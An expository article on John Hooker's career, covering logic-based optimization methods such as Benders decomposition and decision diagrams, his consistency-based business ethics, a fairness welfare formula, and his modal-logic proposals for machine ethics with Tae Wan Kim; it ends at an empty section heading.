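# John Hooker: from operations research and logic to machine ethics

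## Education, early career and the use of logic in optimization

John N. Hooker is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Tepper School of Business in Pittsburgh. He holds doctorates in philosophy and operations research, and his main contribution to optimization is a group of methods that borrow from formal logic. He also held a chair in business ethics, and with his colleague Tae Wan Kim he proposed using modal logic to state ethical principles for machines. It is not obvious how much his work on ethics owes to his work on optimization, or how much both owe to his early training in logic.

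Operations research uses mathematical models to make decisions such as scheduling, routing and assignment. It is more obscure than ethics, though people encounter it whenever they book a flight or wait for a parcel, as Hooker pointed out in *Good and Bad Futures for Constraint Programming (and Operations Research)* (2007). He had learned long before not to tell strangers that he did operations research, because they took him for a surgeon. Deontological ethics starts from duties and principles; Hooker's version starts from the consistency of an agent's reasons for acting.

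### Two doctorates

Hooker received his first degree from Princeton in 1971 and his doctorate in philosophy from Vanderbilt in 1974, according to Carnegie Mellon University's profile *John Hooker*. His Vanderbilt thesis was in quantified modal logic, as he mentions in *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* (2019). Modal logic adds "necessarily" and "possibly" to ordinary logic, and quantified modal logic also has "every" and "some". Quantified modal logic can express the difference between a property a thing must have and one it merely happens to have. Hooker spent the rest of the decade defending essentialism, the view that things have some of their properties necessarily, in papers such as "In support of essences" (1978) and "Why essentialism is true" (1979).

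Hooker's publications then shifted towards transport and energy. In 1979, he published "A refutation of idealism" in the journal *Kant-Studien* and gave a paper on the problems of a database of transport energy use. Over the next few years he wrote a report for the US Department of Energy on energy consumption in transport, a study of how a sudden fuel shortage would affect freight, and a review of transport network models for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He and two co-authors also worked out how to drive a car using the least fuel, a problem in optimal control.

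Hooker received his second doctorate from the University of Tennessee in August 1984, under Robert S. Garfinkel. The university's record lists his major as management science, a field that Hooker says nobody has managed to separate cleanly from operations research. In his thesis, *Nonlinear network location models*, Hooker (1984) studied where to put a facility on a road or communications network to minimize the cost of serving everyone. Existing techniques handled costs that rise in proportion to distance and a few other cases, but public-sector problems often involve other kinds of cost. An ambulance station, for example, might be judged by its worst response time or by how unequally it serves different districts. Hooker included "social inequity" among the costs a planner could minimize.

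A network with loops can have many locations that are best locally but only one that is best overall. This does not happen on a tree, which has no loops, if the cost is a convex function of distance (roughly, one that curves upward). So Hooker cut the network into treelike pieces and solved the problem on each. Hooker (1986) reported in *Solving Nonlinear Single-Facility Network Location Problems* that the method generally needs to examine only a fraction of the pieces and works particularly well on real rather than random networks.

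Hooker's 2019 survey mentions his move from metaphysics to operations research in half a sentence and gives no reason for it. His transport work is the most likely link, since he was reviewing network models in 1982 and had a thesis on networks two years later, but this is a guess based on titles and dates.

### Logical inference as arithmetic

Hooker joined Carnegie Mellon in 1984, according to an older Tepper biography on the *John Hooker* page of Coursalytics, a directory of business courses. By his own account, he returned to logic after going to Rutgers University in 1986 to hear a series of lectures by Robert Jeroslow, who had also trained in formal logic before taking up optimization. Jeroslow had found that a certain type of logic problem can be written as a linear program, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. When the logical statements contradict each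 other, a by-product of the linear program, its "dual solution", encodes a proof of the contradiction. Jeroslow died two years after the lectures. Hooker went on to develop the general idea that logical inference and mathematical optimization can each be used to solve problems in the other field.

A tiny case is enough to see it. Take two statements: "x or y" and "not-x or y". If x is false, the first statement requires y. If x is true, the second does. Either way y is true, and logicians call the step that draws this conclusion resolution. Now let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The statements become inequalities:

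x + y ≥ 1

(1 − x) + y ≥ 1

Adding the inequalities eliminates x and leaves 2y ≥ 1, or y ≥ 1/2. Since y can only be 0 or 1, the bound rounds up to y = 1, the same conclusion that resolution gives.

The rounding is needed because the point x = 1/2, y = 1/2 satisfies both original inequalities, so a solver that ignores the whole-number restriction could stop there. The new inequality cuts off this point, which is why specialists call it a cutting plane. Vašek Chvátal proved in 1973 that adding and rounding, repeated often enough, yields every inequality that follows from a given set when the variables are 0 or 1. Resolution is complete in the same sense for "or" statements, which logicians call clauses. According to Hooker, a resolution procedure is central to Chvátal's proof. Hooker showed in 1989 that one round of adding and rounding yields exactly the clauses that can be derived by a restricted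 form of resolution, in which every step uses at least one of the original clauses.

Optimization can also answer questions that look purely logical. George Boole, the nineteenth-century founder of Boolean algebra, wanted to reason with statements that are only probable. For example, if A has probability 0.9, "A implies B" has probability 0.8 and "B implies C" has probability 0.4, the problem is to find the probability of C. There are eight ways to make A, B and C true or false, each with an unknown probability, and the given probabilities can be written as linear equations in these unknowns. Minimizing and maximizing the total probability of the cases in which C is true shows that C may have any probability from 0.1 to 0.4. Boole's inference problem is a linear program, although he posed it long before the term existed.

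With Vijay Chandru, Hooker used a rounding theorem from integer programming (optimization over whole numbers) to enlarge the class of satisfiability problems that a fast, simple inference method can solve. The task in a satisfiability problem is to determine whether any assignment of true and false makes every clause in a set true. The same line of research revealed the "phase transition" in such problems, an abrupt change from nearly always satisfiable to nearly never as clauses are added. An author note carried by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln credits Hooker as the first to observe it, though an author note is weak evidence of priority. The Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences (INFORMS) lists Hooker as the 1991 winner of its annual prize for the best work on the border between operations research and computer science.

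### Logic-based Benders decomposition

In the early 1960s Jacques Benders devised a method for solving problems that become easy once some of their variables have fixed values. The solver first chooses values for those variables (the master problem), then solves what is left (the subproblem). It uses the subproblem's dual solution to build a new constraint on the master variables, called a Benders cut, which excludes the bad choice and others like it. Then it repeats the process. Because the cut comes from the dual, the subproblem has to be a linear program or, in a 1972 extension, a continuous nonlinear one, and scheduling problems are usually neither.

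Hooker removed the restriction by treating the dual as a search for a proof. For any problem of minimizing a cost, his "inference dual" is the problem of finding the largest number v such that the constraints prove, by some agreed rules of inference, that the cost is at least v. If the only rule is to add up non-negative multiples of the constraints, the inference dual is the textbook dual of linear programming. If the subproblem is a scheduling problem, the proof is the reasoning the scheduling solver used to show that it could do no better. The proof is useful because it seldom depends on every detail of the trial assignment it was made for, so it also proves something about other assignments.

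The idea took several years to reach its general form. *Scheduling a Dynamic Aircraft Repair Shop with Limited Repair Resources*, a 2014 paper, credits the idea to a 1995 paper by Hooker and Hong Yan, which applied Benders decomposition to verifying logic circuits. Hooker cites his 2000 book and a 2003 article with G. Ottosson, which gave the general statement.

Suppose three jobs take 2, 3 and 4 hours. Two machines can each do one job at a time, and all the jobs must finish within 6 hours. Each job costs 1 on machine one and 3 on machine two.

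1. The master problem looks only at cost, so its best solution puts all three jobs on machine one, for a total of 3.
2. The subproblem tries to schedule them and fails, because 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 hours.
3. The solver looks for the reason. It drops the 2-hour job and tries again: 3 + 4 = 7, still too long. If it drops either of the others as well, the schedule fits. The 3-hour and 4-hour jobs are therefore enough to cause the failure on their own.
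4. The cut follows: at least one of those two jobs must leave machine one.
5. The master problem, with this cut added, moves one of them to machine two, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Both ways of doing so fit within 6 hours.

The procedure stops there, which proves that 5 is the lowest possible cost, because the master problem has fewer constraints than the full problem and so its optimum cannot be higher. Step 3 saves work. If the solver had only ruled out putting all three jobs on machine one, the next master solution might have moved the 2-hour job, which also costs 5, and the schedule would have failed again. The cut, "the 3-hour job is not on machine one, or the 4-hour job is not on machine one", is also a clause of the earlier kind.

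If the aim were to finish early instead of cheaply, the cut would be a lower bound on the finishing time that depends on which jobs leave machine one. All three jobs take 9 hours there, so any other assignment keeps the machine busy for at least 9 hours minus the length of the jobs removed. In general, each round adds a bound of the form z ≥ B(x), where z is the quantity being minimized, x is the assignment and B(x) is the lower bound that the latest proof gives for x. The master problem's optimum never falls as bounds accumulate. When it equals the value of the best full solution found so far, that solution is optimal. Hooker and Ottosson proved that this must happen after finitely many rounds if the number of possible assignments is finite.

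In real applications, a scheduling solver does not usually give access to its proof, so one has to recover the premises by removing jobs and solving again, as in step 3. Hooker, in *Logic-based Benders Decomposition for Large-scale Optimization* (2019), also stresses that the master problem should contain a rough version of the subproblem, such as a constraint that the jobs on a machine cannot need more hours than the machine has. In the toy case, that constraint alone would solve the problem at the first attempt, but when jobs have different release times and deadlines it only narrows the choice. The larger drawback is that someone has to design new cuts for each class of problem, as the aircraft repair paper also notes. The modeling system MiniZinc has since automated the method, but Hooker thinks that automation may make it less powerful, because people are better than machines at spotting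 the structure of a problem.

A 2022 article on planning under uncertainty, whose abstract ExpertFile's *John Hooker* reproduces, compared logic-based Benders decomposition with an established alternative, the integer L-shaped method, on two-stage problems with a scheduling task in the second stage. A variant called branch and check, which solves the master problem only once and adds cuts during the search, was up to several orders of magnitude faster (one order is a factor of ten) and could solve much larger problems. According to the article, this was mainly because of the time the integer L-shaped method spent producing classical Benders cuts. Andre Cire, Elvin Çoban and Hooker compared logic-based Benders decomposition with the best general-purpose solvers on the ordinary assignment and scheduling problem, and again found it several orders of magnitude faster. Those solvers were for mixed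 integer programming (linear constraints with some whole-number variables) and for constraint programming.

For another test, Çoban and Hooker deliberately chose a problem that does not split naturally, scheduling many jobs on a single machine over a long time horizon, and divided the horizon into segments. When the aim was to minimize cost or finish early, constraint programming solved almost none of the instances and mixed integer programming failed on many, while logic-based Benders decomposition failed on one. Its advantage was smaller when the aim was to minimize lateness, and constraint programming solved a few of those instances almost instantly.

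Hooker was involved in all of these comparisons, so they call for some caution, but there is also outside evidence. When the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned part of the television spectrum to wireless companies, it had to find new frequencies for nearly 3,000 American and Canadian stations under about 2.7 million pairwise restrictions on interference. The team that worked on the problem solved it to optimality with a logic-based Benders decomposition and won the 2018 Franz Edelman Award. However, Hooker's own survey of applications includes a door-to-door transport service for the elderly where plain constraint programming did better.

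### Against the algorithm race

Hooker had already criticized this sort of contest in the 1990s, in "Needed: An empirical science of algorithms" (1994) and "Testing heuristics: We have it all wrong" (1996). A race between two programs shows which is faster on a given set of problems but not why, and the result may depend on who wrote the better code or who picked the problems. He wanted controlled experiments instead, in which the researcher varies one feature at a time and tests a hypothesis about its effect.

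In 1995, Hooker and V. Vinay tested rules for choosing which variable to try next in a satisfiability problem. Jeroslow and a colleague had proposed one popular rule and given a plausible rationale for it. Hooker and Vinay's experiments refuted the rationale, even though the rule worked. They then found a different explanation that fitted the results and used it to design better rules.

By 2007 Hooker had extended this complaint to the whole field, arguing that operations research should be an empirical science of human activities, as biology is a science of living things. In his view, a scheduling model that permits a schedule no factory can carry out is false, and the researcher should revise or reject it. Journals should publish models for what they explain, without requiring a faster algorithm. This position is in slight tension with the reputation of his best-known method, logic-based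 Benders decomposition, which rests largely on speed. The two are compatible, though, because a logic-based Benders cut records why a plan failed, which a list of running times doesn't show.

### Constraint programming and decision diagrams

In the 2007 essay, Hooker also argued against separating operations research from constraint programming. Constraint programming is a computer science method that solves a problem by using its constraints to rule out possible values. If a job takes 4 hours and must finish by hour 6, it cannot start after hour 2, so the solver deletes the later start times and passes the shorter list to the next constraint, which may rule out more. The method developed from logic programming. Hooker thought it had the same subject as operations research and differed only in technique, which he considered a poor way to define a science. He wanted a single system that included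 every technique, with no separate solvers.

Logic-based Benders decomposition can combine mixed integer programming, which handles the assignment, with constraint programming, which handles the schedule. Another approach is to build both into one solver, as Hooker did with Ionut Aron and Tallys Yunes in the research system SIMPL. Carnegie Mellon University credits him with the first book on integrating the two fields and with co-chairing the first conference on the subject. According to the older Tepper biography, this research is the basis of two well-known packages, IBM's OPL Studio and SCIP. Hooker himself says only that SCIP demonstrates the approach "to some extent".

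Hooker came to decision diagrams later, and partly by accident. In 2005 H. R. Andersen invited him to speak at the IT University of Copenhagen, where Hooker met a doctoral student, Tarik Hadžić. Circuit designers had long used decision diagrams to represent logical functions. Hooker and Hadžić used them to represent all the solutions of an optimization problem.

The same three jobs can be drawn as a diagram. Two arrows lead out from a starting point, one for each machine that could take the 2-hour job, and each arrow is labeled with its cost. From the end of each arrow, two more lead out for the 3-hour job, and then two for the 4-hour job. Arrows that would load a machine beyond 6 hours are left out. Every path through the diagram is a workable plan, and the shortest path costs 5.

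With hundreds of jobs such a diagram becomes too large to use, so Hooker, Hadžić, Andersen and another student, P. Tiedemann, proposed a "relaxed" version that merges points. Suppose we merge the point where machine one has 5 hours of work and machine two has none with the point where they have 2 and 3, and keep the lower figure for each machine, which gives 2 and 0. The 4-hour job now seems to fit on machine one, and a path appears that puts all three jobs there for a cost of 3. No such plan exists, but the diagram still proves that no plan costs less than 3. A search can use bounds of this kind to discard many options at once, and can tighten them by merging fewer points. Hooker reports that, at least in some cases, the bounds are tighter and quicker to compute than those from the cutting planes in a leading commercial-grade solver. He notes that the diagrams suit problems that one can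 solve as a sequence of decisions.

In 2018 the INFORMS Optimization Society gave Hooker its Khachiyan Prize for lifetime achievement. The citation, on INFORMS's page *John N. Hooker*, lists his work on constraint programming, logic-based Benders decomposition and decision diagrams, and adds that many of the best solvers for discrete problems use his results on logical inference. He also received the Research Excellence Award of the Association for Constraint Programming, so both communities he wanted to merge have honored him. On April 11, 2022, Carnegie Mellon named him a University Professor. *Hebert, Hooker and Kraut Named University Professors* (Kerwin, 2022) describes this as the highest distinction open to the university's faculty.

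## Business ethics as a test of consistent reasons

Hooker returned to philosophy slowly. After his papers on essentialism, his Carnegie Mellon University profile lists almost only work on transport, logic and optimization until 1998, when he wrote an article on etiquette abroad. He published a book, *Working Across Cultures*, in 2003 and his first titles on business ethics in 2004. He has lived and worked in ten countries, and business practice abroad seems to have led him back to philosophy.

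Hooker was the founding director of Carnegie Mellon's Center for International Corporate Responsibility and developed the Tepper School's ethics program. Between 2004 and 2009 he edited four volumes on international corporate responsibility with Peter Madsen and others. He also organized ethics conferences in China, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to Porchlight Books' *About John Hooker*. He held the T. Jerome Holleran chair in Business Ethics and Social Responsibility by about 2010, judging by an author note at Akademibokhandeln that also lists a part-time visiting post at the London School of Economics from 2009 to 2011.

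In 2004 Hooker founded the *Journal of Business Ethics Education*, which Carnegie Mellon describes as the only academic journal on teaching the subject. In its first volume, *How to Teach Ethics* (Hartman and Hartman, 2004) accused the association of American business schools of calling for stronger ethics programs while rejecting the best way to get ethics into the curriculum. Hooker's own contribution, "The case against business ethics education: A study in bad arguments", argued against people who thought business schools should not teach ethics at all. One of their arguments was that ethics is something people feel, so there is nothing to study.

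In *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, a short essay that accompanied his book *Taking Ethics Seriously* (2018), Hooker argued that feelings give no guidance in the cases where people need it. Most people feel that cheating in an exam is wrong, but they have opposite feelings about which videos YouTube should take down or which asylum seekers a country should admit, and feelings alone cannot settle the disagreement. Even the easy cases are less secure than they look, since in many years of teaching Hooker had never met a student who could tell him why cheating is wrong. He didn't blame the students, because he had not seen a rigorous ethical argument himself until graduate school. He proposed that people agree on a few principles before discussing any particular case, and keep to them even when the result is unwelcome.

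### What makes a choice rational

Hooker had already written a textbook on this plan, *Business Ethics as Rational Choice* (2010), which begins with the conditions for rational choice and then works through MBA students' dilemmas and business cases. The term "rational choice" comes from economics, where people choose rationally if they get as much as they can of whatever they want. Hooker's standard, as he explained in the later essay, applies to the reasons for a choice, which must be consistent with each other and with everyone else acting on them.

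Suppose a student cheats because the chance of being caught is small and a good grade will lead to a good job. Hooker does not call this choice rational, though an economist may if the student has judged the odds correctly. If those reasons justify cheating for this student, they justify it for every student in the same position. But if all of them cheated, grades would become meaningless or the school would crack down, and either way cheating would stop working. The student has to believe both that these reasons justify cheating and that other people should not act on them.

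In the 2018 essay, an action must also pass tests of utility (total benefit) and respect for autonomy. Autonomy was part of the theory well before then, since the textbook's third chapter is titled "Distributive Justice and Autonomy", but the title doesn't show whether autonomy was already a separate test.

The essay shows why Hooker wanted more than one test. In his account, Ford decided in the 1970s not to repair the Pinto's gas tank, which could explode, although the repair would have cost only $11 per car and prevented a projected 180 deaths. For 12.5 million cars, the total would have been $137.5 million, or about $760,000 per death prevented. If the accepted value of a life is lower than that and we ignore injuries, doing nothing produces the greater total benefit. Hooker thinks the managers were well-meaning and conscientious but applied only the utility test.

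Ford's decision fails Hooker's autonomy principle. Hooker analyzes choices as action plans, conditional rules of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". The principle forbids an agent to adopt an action plan that the agent is rationally bound to believe interferes with the ethical action plans of others. Ford's managers could not rationally doubt that the defect would kill and injure people, and they acknowledged this. The principle applies even though they did not know which drivers would die.

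Every car maker knows that some of its customers will die on the road, but Hooker uses consent to distinguish selling sound cars from selling the Pinto. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) gives the example of a patient who plans to travel next month and signs a release before surgery. The patient now plans to travel if there are no complications, so a complication does not interfere with the plan. Buyers of sound cars accept the ordinary risks of driving in the same way, but Pinto buyers could not accept a defect that nobody had told them about. Ford might therefore have passed the autonomy test with the same car if it had clearly warned buyers.

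The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the famous figures came from a document Ford had sent to regulators about fuel leaks in rollover accidents, and that the 12.5 million vehicles were the whole industry's yearly sales. Hooker's point about the form of the reasoning still holds, but his account of what Ford's managers decided, and why, may be wrong.

### The convenient lie and the Frank family

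The argument against cheating applies the generalization principle, which requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Hooker and Kim derive the principle from the premise that reason is universal, meaning that a reason's validity does not depend on who has it. Hooker grants that he cannot prove this premise, but he replies that scientists take it as a working hypothesis and that nothing stronger is needed for ethics.

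Suppose a man lies just because it is convenient. If convenience justifies the lie for him, it justifies lying for anyone who would find it convenient, so he is choosing a policy for everyone, whether or not he thinks of it that way. He also knows that if everyone followed the policy, people would stop believing what they were told on such occasions, and the lies would deceive no one. Because his own lie works only if people believe him, he is both choosing the policy for everyone and not choosing it for everyone.

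The man's reason for lying is inconsistent with the assumption that others lie for the same reason. This is true even if they never do, and even if he is quite sure that most people will go on telling the truth. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a prediction that one lie will lead to others.

Critics often complain that arguments of this kind forbid too much. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher from whom Hooker's approach descends, held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where the victim is. Hooker disagrees, citing the people in an Amsterdam office building who told the police they did not know where Anne Frank and her family were, when the family was hiding upstairs.

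They lied to keep the hiding place secret. If everyone with that reason lied, the police would probably stop believing such denials, but they still would not know where to look, because people with nobody to hide would say the same thing. The lie passes the test because it serves its purpose even if nobody believes it, unlike the convenient lie, which works only if someone does.

Much depends on how one states the reason. If the aim was to persuade the police to leave without searching, they had to believe the lie after all, and it looks much more like the convenient lie. Hooker and Kim require the statement to capture the agent's true reason in full generality, and this requirement is harder to apply when someone has to write the reason down as a rule for a machine.

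### Can consistency produce duties?

G. W. F. Hegel objected in 1820 that Kant's test had no content of its own. He argued that a world without property contains no contradiction, so universal theft contradicts nothing unless we have already assumed that property ought to exist. One can make the same objection about lying, because a world in which nobody believes anybody is possible, even though it would be miserable.

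Hooker's wording largely avoids this objection because he looks for a contradiction with the agent's own purpose. The liar wants to deceive someone and could not do so if everyone lied, even if a world of universal lying is possible. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose reconstruction of the argument Hooker and Kim recommend, argues similarly in "Consistency in Action" (1985). In her account, someone who intends an end must also intend some adequate means to it and accept the foreseeable results. A plan can therefore fail when everyone adopts it, even though it is possible for everyone to adopt it.

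The weakness of this reply is that it excuses anyone whose purpose does not depend on what other people do. A man who kills a rival out of hatred needs nobody's trust, and he would still achieve his purpose if everyone who hated a rival did the same. The generalization principle provides little basis for condemning him, so Hooker has to rely on the autonomy principle instead.

He thinks that principle follows from consistency too. Suppose Ann interferes with Ben's plans for certain reasons. Ben could conceivably have the same reasons for interfering with hers. Since reasons hold for everyone, Ann is endorsing interference with her own plans in that case. She has therefore decided both to carry out her plans and not to carry them out.

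This is the weakest step in the theory. Ann can admit that Ben would be justified in trying to stop her without deciding that he should succeed, just as a tennis player can admit that her opponent has good reason to try to win. Christine Korsgaard, another Kantian whom Hooker and Kim cite, concedes the general point in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She writes, in effect, that consistency can make me accept that your desires are reasons for you but cannot make me treat them as reasons for me. She tries to close the gap by arguing that reasons are public in the way that word meanings are. Hooker's argument needs a similar addition, because "reason is universal", read as a claim about which inferences are valid, does not close the gap.

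Universalization tests can also rule out acts that are not wrong. Someone who drives to work at six to avoid the traffic would find the roads jammed if every commuter with that reason left at six. The usual Kantian reply is that the driver's real reason is more general. She travels when the roads are quiet, and if everyone tried to do that, the traffic would spread out and most people would be better off. This reply seems right, but it again makes the result depend on stating the reason correctly.

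Even where the test gives the right answer, it may give it for an odd reason. A cheated customer objects to the cheating and would not expect to hear that the salesman's offense was incoherence. Hooker explains why incoherence matters by distinguishing action from mere behavior. A bee's buzzing has only physical causes. Human behavior has physical causes too, but when we can also explain it by the reasons the person took to justify it, Hooker counts it as a free action. Because contradictory reasons explain nothing, he concludes that a person who lies for convenience "is not acting at all" and that the lie is ethically equivalent to a twitch.

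But we don't usually blame people for twitching. Henry Sidgwick raised this difficulty for Kant in 1888: if only rational conduct is free, wrongdoers are not free, and it is hard to see how they can be responsible for what they do. Hooker and Kim suggest the beginnings of a reply when they say that someone with hiccups is still an agent, because he is capable of action even though the hiccup isn't one. Perhaps we blame the liar for failing to use a capacity that he has and the bee lacks. But a man with hiccups has not failed at anything, and a fraud may take months of careful planning.

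It is also doubtful that contradictory reasons explain nothing. A gambler's muddled belief that a slot machine is "due" to pay out explains why he keeps feeding it coins. Hooker would answer that by reasons he means the considerations that the agent consciously takes to justify the act, not psychological causes or motives. On that reading his claim is more plausible, since an incoherent justification fails as a justification. But this supports only the weaker conclusion that the liar acted without justification, not that the liar did not act.

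### A formula for fairness

Hooker was interested in distribution before he worked on business ethics. His 1984 thesis counted inequality among the drawbacks of a badly placed facility, and in 2010, the year of the textbook, he published "Optimality conditions for distributive justice". *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model* (2012), written with H. P. Williams of the London School of Economics, was his most direct attempt to join the two subjects. It proposed a social welfare function, a formula that scores a distribution of benefits across people so that distributions can be compared.

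The formula combines two old ideas. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill wanted the greatest total benefit, no matter who receives it. The philosopher John Rawls wanted to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Following a suggestion that Williams and Cookson had made in 2000, Hooker and Williams used Rawls's rule for two people until it demands too much of one of them, and then switched to the total. If the two people receive benefits u₁ and u₂, the score is

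2 × min(u₁, u₂) + Δ, if the gap between u₁ and u₂ is at most Δ

u₁ + u₂, if the gap is larger

The added Δ in the first line makes the two lines give the same value when the gap is exactly Δ, so the score does not jump. It also makes the score always equal to the larger of the two expressions.

If Δ is 3, an equal split of (5, 5) scores 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. That beats (9, 3), where the gap is 6 and the score is the sum, 12. It ties with (10, 3) and loses to (12, 3), which scores 15. Reducing the second person's share from 5 to 3 therefore raises the score only if the first person gains more than 5.

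Hooker and Williams had health care in mind when they chose to stop giving priority to the worst-off where the gap is widest, a choice that may seem perverse. They had benefits measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are). Suppose one of two patients is very hard to treat. To make them equally healthy, a hospital would have to take a great deal from the other patient, and the last resources spent on the first would do almost no good. In this setting, a large gap is usually a sign that equality would require a great sacrifice from other patients.

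Someone still has to choose Δ, and Hooker and Williams admitted that its level is a matter of judgment. They preferred it to a simple weighted sum of the two aims because it has a meaning that people can discuss. It is the amount of inequality, in life years or another unit, at which efficiency starts to count. They suggested working out the allocations for several values of Δ in typical cases, showing them to the people affected, and adopting the value whose results are most popular or least objectionable. The same value would then apply to every budget.

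In his ethics, Hooker also prefers to settle the rule first and apply it consistently, but he arrives at the rule differently. Hooker and Williams defended their mixture partly by citing evidence that most people favor helping the worst-off, at least in health care, but think it unreasonable to do so without limit. They then let people's reactions to cases determine the threshold, Δ. In his ethics, by contrast, Hooker asks us to keep the principle even when we dislike the outcome. The generalization principle does not help to choose Δ either, because an official could apply a threshold of 3 or 30 to everyone without contradiction.

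The influence of his earlier work on optimization is clearer. The two lines of the formula are sets of linear inequalities joined by a logical "or", and a single yes-or-no variable turns them into a mixed integer program. For larger populations, Hooker and Williams needed only one such variable per person. They proved that their formulation was "sharp", a term they took from Jeroslow, meaning that a solver can ignore the yes-or-no restriction without changing the optimal value. This may no longer hold once a budget or other practical constraints are added. Even with those constraints, standard software solved health-planning problems with a thousand groups or more in a few seconds.

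The version for many people has a flaw, which Hooker and Violet Chen described in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020). Among people whose benefit is within Δ of the lowest, only the lowest benefit affects the score. With Δ at 3, the distributions (3, 6, 12) and (3, 3, 12) get the same score, even though the second person has half as much in the latter and nobody has more.

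## Ethical rules for machines in modal logic

Hooker developed his ethical principles for people, mainly managers and students. In 2018 he and Tae Wan Kim applied them to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically. Kim is a business ethicist with a first degree in philosophy and a 2012 doctorate in ethics and legal studies from the University of Pennsylvania, according to ExpertFile's *Tae Wan Kim*. Carnegie Mellon University lists both men on the Tepper School's small ethics faculty. Neither appears to have explained in print how they came to work together.

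Hooker was interested in robots before then. According to an August 2014 Business Insider article, which Carnegie Mellon University excerpts in its profile of him, he once told a class on robot ethics that in theory there is nothing wrong with hurting a robot, but that if we regard the robot as a social being, damaging it reflects badly on us. The article compares this to stopping young children from hurting ants, in case they go on to bite their classmates. Hooker's work with Kim is instead about how machines should treat people.

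### Learning ethics from ethicists

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, by Hooker and Kim, started from the work of Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. The Andersons had written a program called Jeremy that chose whichever action would produce the most net pleasure, according to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, a survey by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020). But maximizing total pleasure can mean sacrificing one person for the good of many, so the Andersons turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross thought that we have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one outweighs it, and that when duties conflict, we have to rely on the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people.

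The Andersons' later programs learn from such convictions. Suppose a doctor has prescribed a drug that will make a patient a little more comfortable if the patient takes it at a certain time. A machine reminds the patient, who refuses. Should the machine notify a supervisor? The Andersons scored each option on three duties, which were to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy:

Notify: (0, 1, −2)

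Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

Neither option does harm. Notifying secures the benefit but, in the Andersons' view, violates the patient's autonomy, which counts for more. They took the correct answer, "don't notify", from a book on medical decisions by the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock.

The Andersons gave their program four of the 18 possible cases of this type, with the answers. The program used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It arrived at the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting the refusal would either do some harm or lose a large benefit. The principle also gave the answers that ethicists favored in the other 14 cases.

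Hooker and Kim objected that such a system depends on the intuitions it learns from. Intuitions are not arguments, and experiments have found that people's moral intuitions vary with irrelevant details. The Andersons could reply that they relied on professional ethicists, but Hooker and Kim cited evidence that ethicists are no better. This evidence is indirect because the review they cited compared ethicists' beliefs with their behavior and did not examine their intuitions, as Hooker and Kim admitted in a footnote.

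Hooker and Kim also thought it inconsistent to build self-driving cars because humans make mistakes and then have machines copy human intuitions. But braking too late is a different kind of mistake from misjudging what is right. Their argument is stronger for cases on which ethicists disagree. The Andersons would not let machines make decisions in those cases, but doing nothing is often a decision too. For example, if the machine says nothing until the ethicists agree, the supervisor does not find out about the medication.

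Kim later co-wrote a more conciliatory paper, *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), with both Andersons and many others. It proposes expressing ethical principles as formulas and measuring the intuitions of experts and the public about particular cases. Where a principle and an intuition conflict, researchers would revise one or the other.

Hooker and Kim had a separate objection to giving autonomy a score. Suppose a company testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison for a fraud she did not commit, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh them. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. The score needed therefore depends on the number of shareholders, even though the company does the same thing to the manager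 in both cases.

This assumes that the program adds up the scores. Dyoub and colleagues describe the Andersons' medical programs this way, but the Andersons themselves describe a program that subtracts one option's scores from the other's, duty by duty, and checks whether the differences reach minimum levels that it has learned. A rule of this form could protect the manager however many people stood to gain. But the program would learn the rule only if ethicists had judged similar cases that way, so it would still depend on their intuitions.

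### Reasons as formulas

Hooker and Kim instead treat a rule for a machine as an action plan, because an action plan's conditional form is already close to a line of code. They take the programmer, not the machine, to be the agent, and ask whether the programmer can ethically give the machine that rule.

Their first example is human. A shopper in a department store sees watches in an open case, with no guards or cameras, and steals one. The action plan has two reasons and an act:

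C₁: I would like a new watch.

C₂: I can get away with stealing one.

A: I will steal the watch.

Hooker and Kim write this as C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A, where ∧ means "and". The arrow means that the shopper takes the two reasons to be sufficient for stealing the watch. The list must be complete, so the shopper must be willing to steal whenever both reasons apply. If the shopper would hold back when an employee might lose a job over the theft, "nobody will lose their job" belongs on the list. Each reason must also be necessary.

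To test such plans, Hooker and Kim borrowed the symbols of modal logic, the subject of Hooker's first thesis, and changed their meanings. □ usually means "necessarily" and ◇ "possibly". Here, □S means that it would be irrational for the agent to deny S, and ◇S means that the agent can rationally believe S. They also write P(S) for "it is physically possible for S to be true". An action plan passes the generalization test only if

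◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

The letter a stands for the agent. C(a) means that all the reasons apply to the agent, and A(a) means that the agent performs the act. The last part means that everyone (∀x) with those reasons does the same. The agent must be able to rationally believe that all of this could be true at once.

The shopper cannot. Many other customers would like a watch and could take one just as easily. If they all took one, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system, and C₂ would no longer be true.

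Taken literally, though, the formula is more lenient than this argument. It is physically possible for a shop to lose watches every day and never lock the case. Hooker and Kim must mean something stronger by "possible", perhaps "realistic, given how shops behave", so a programmer needs to know about shops as well as logic to apply the formula. They accept that the principles require factual knowledge, but claim that the programmer can apply them without moral intuitions.

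### Interference and utility

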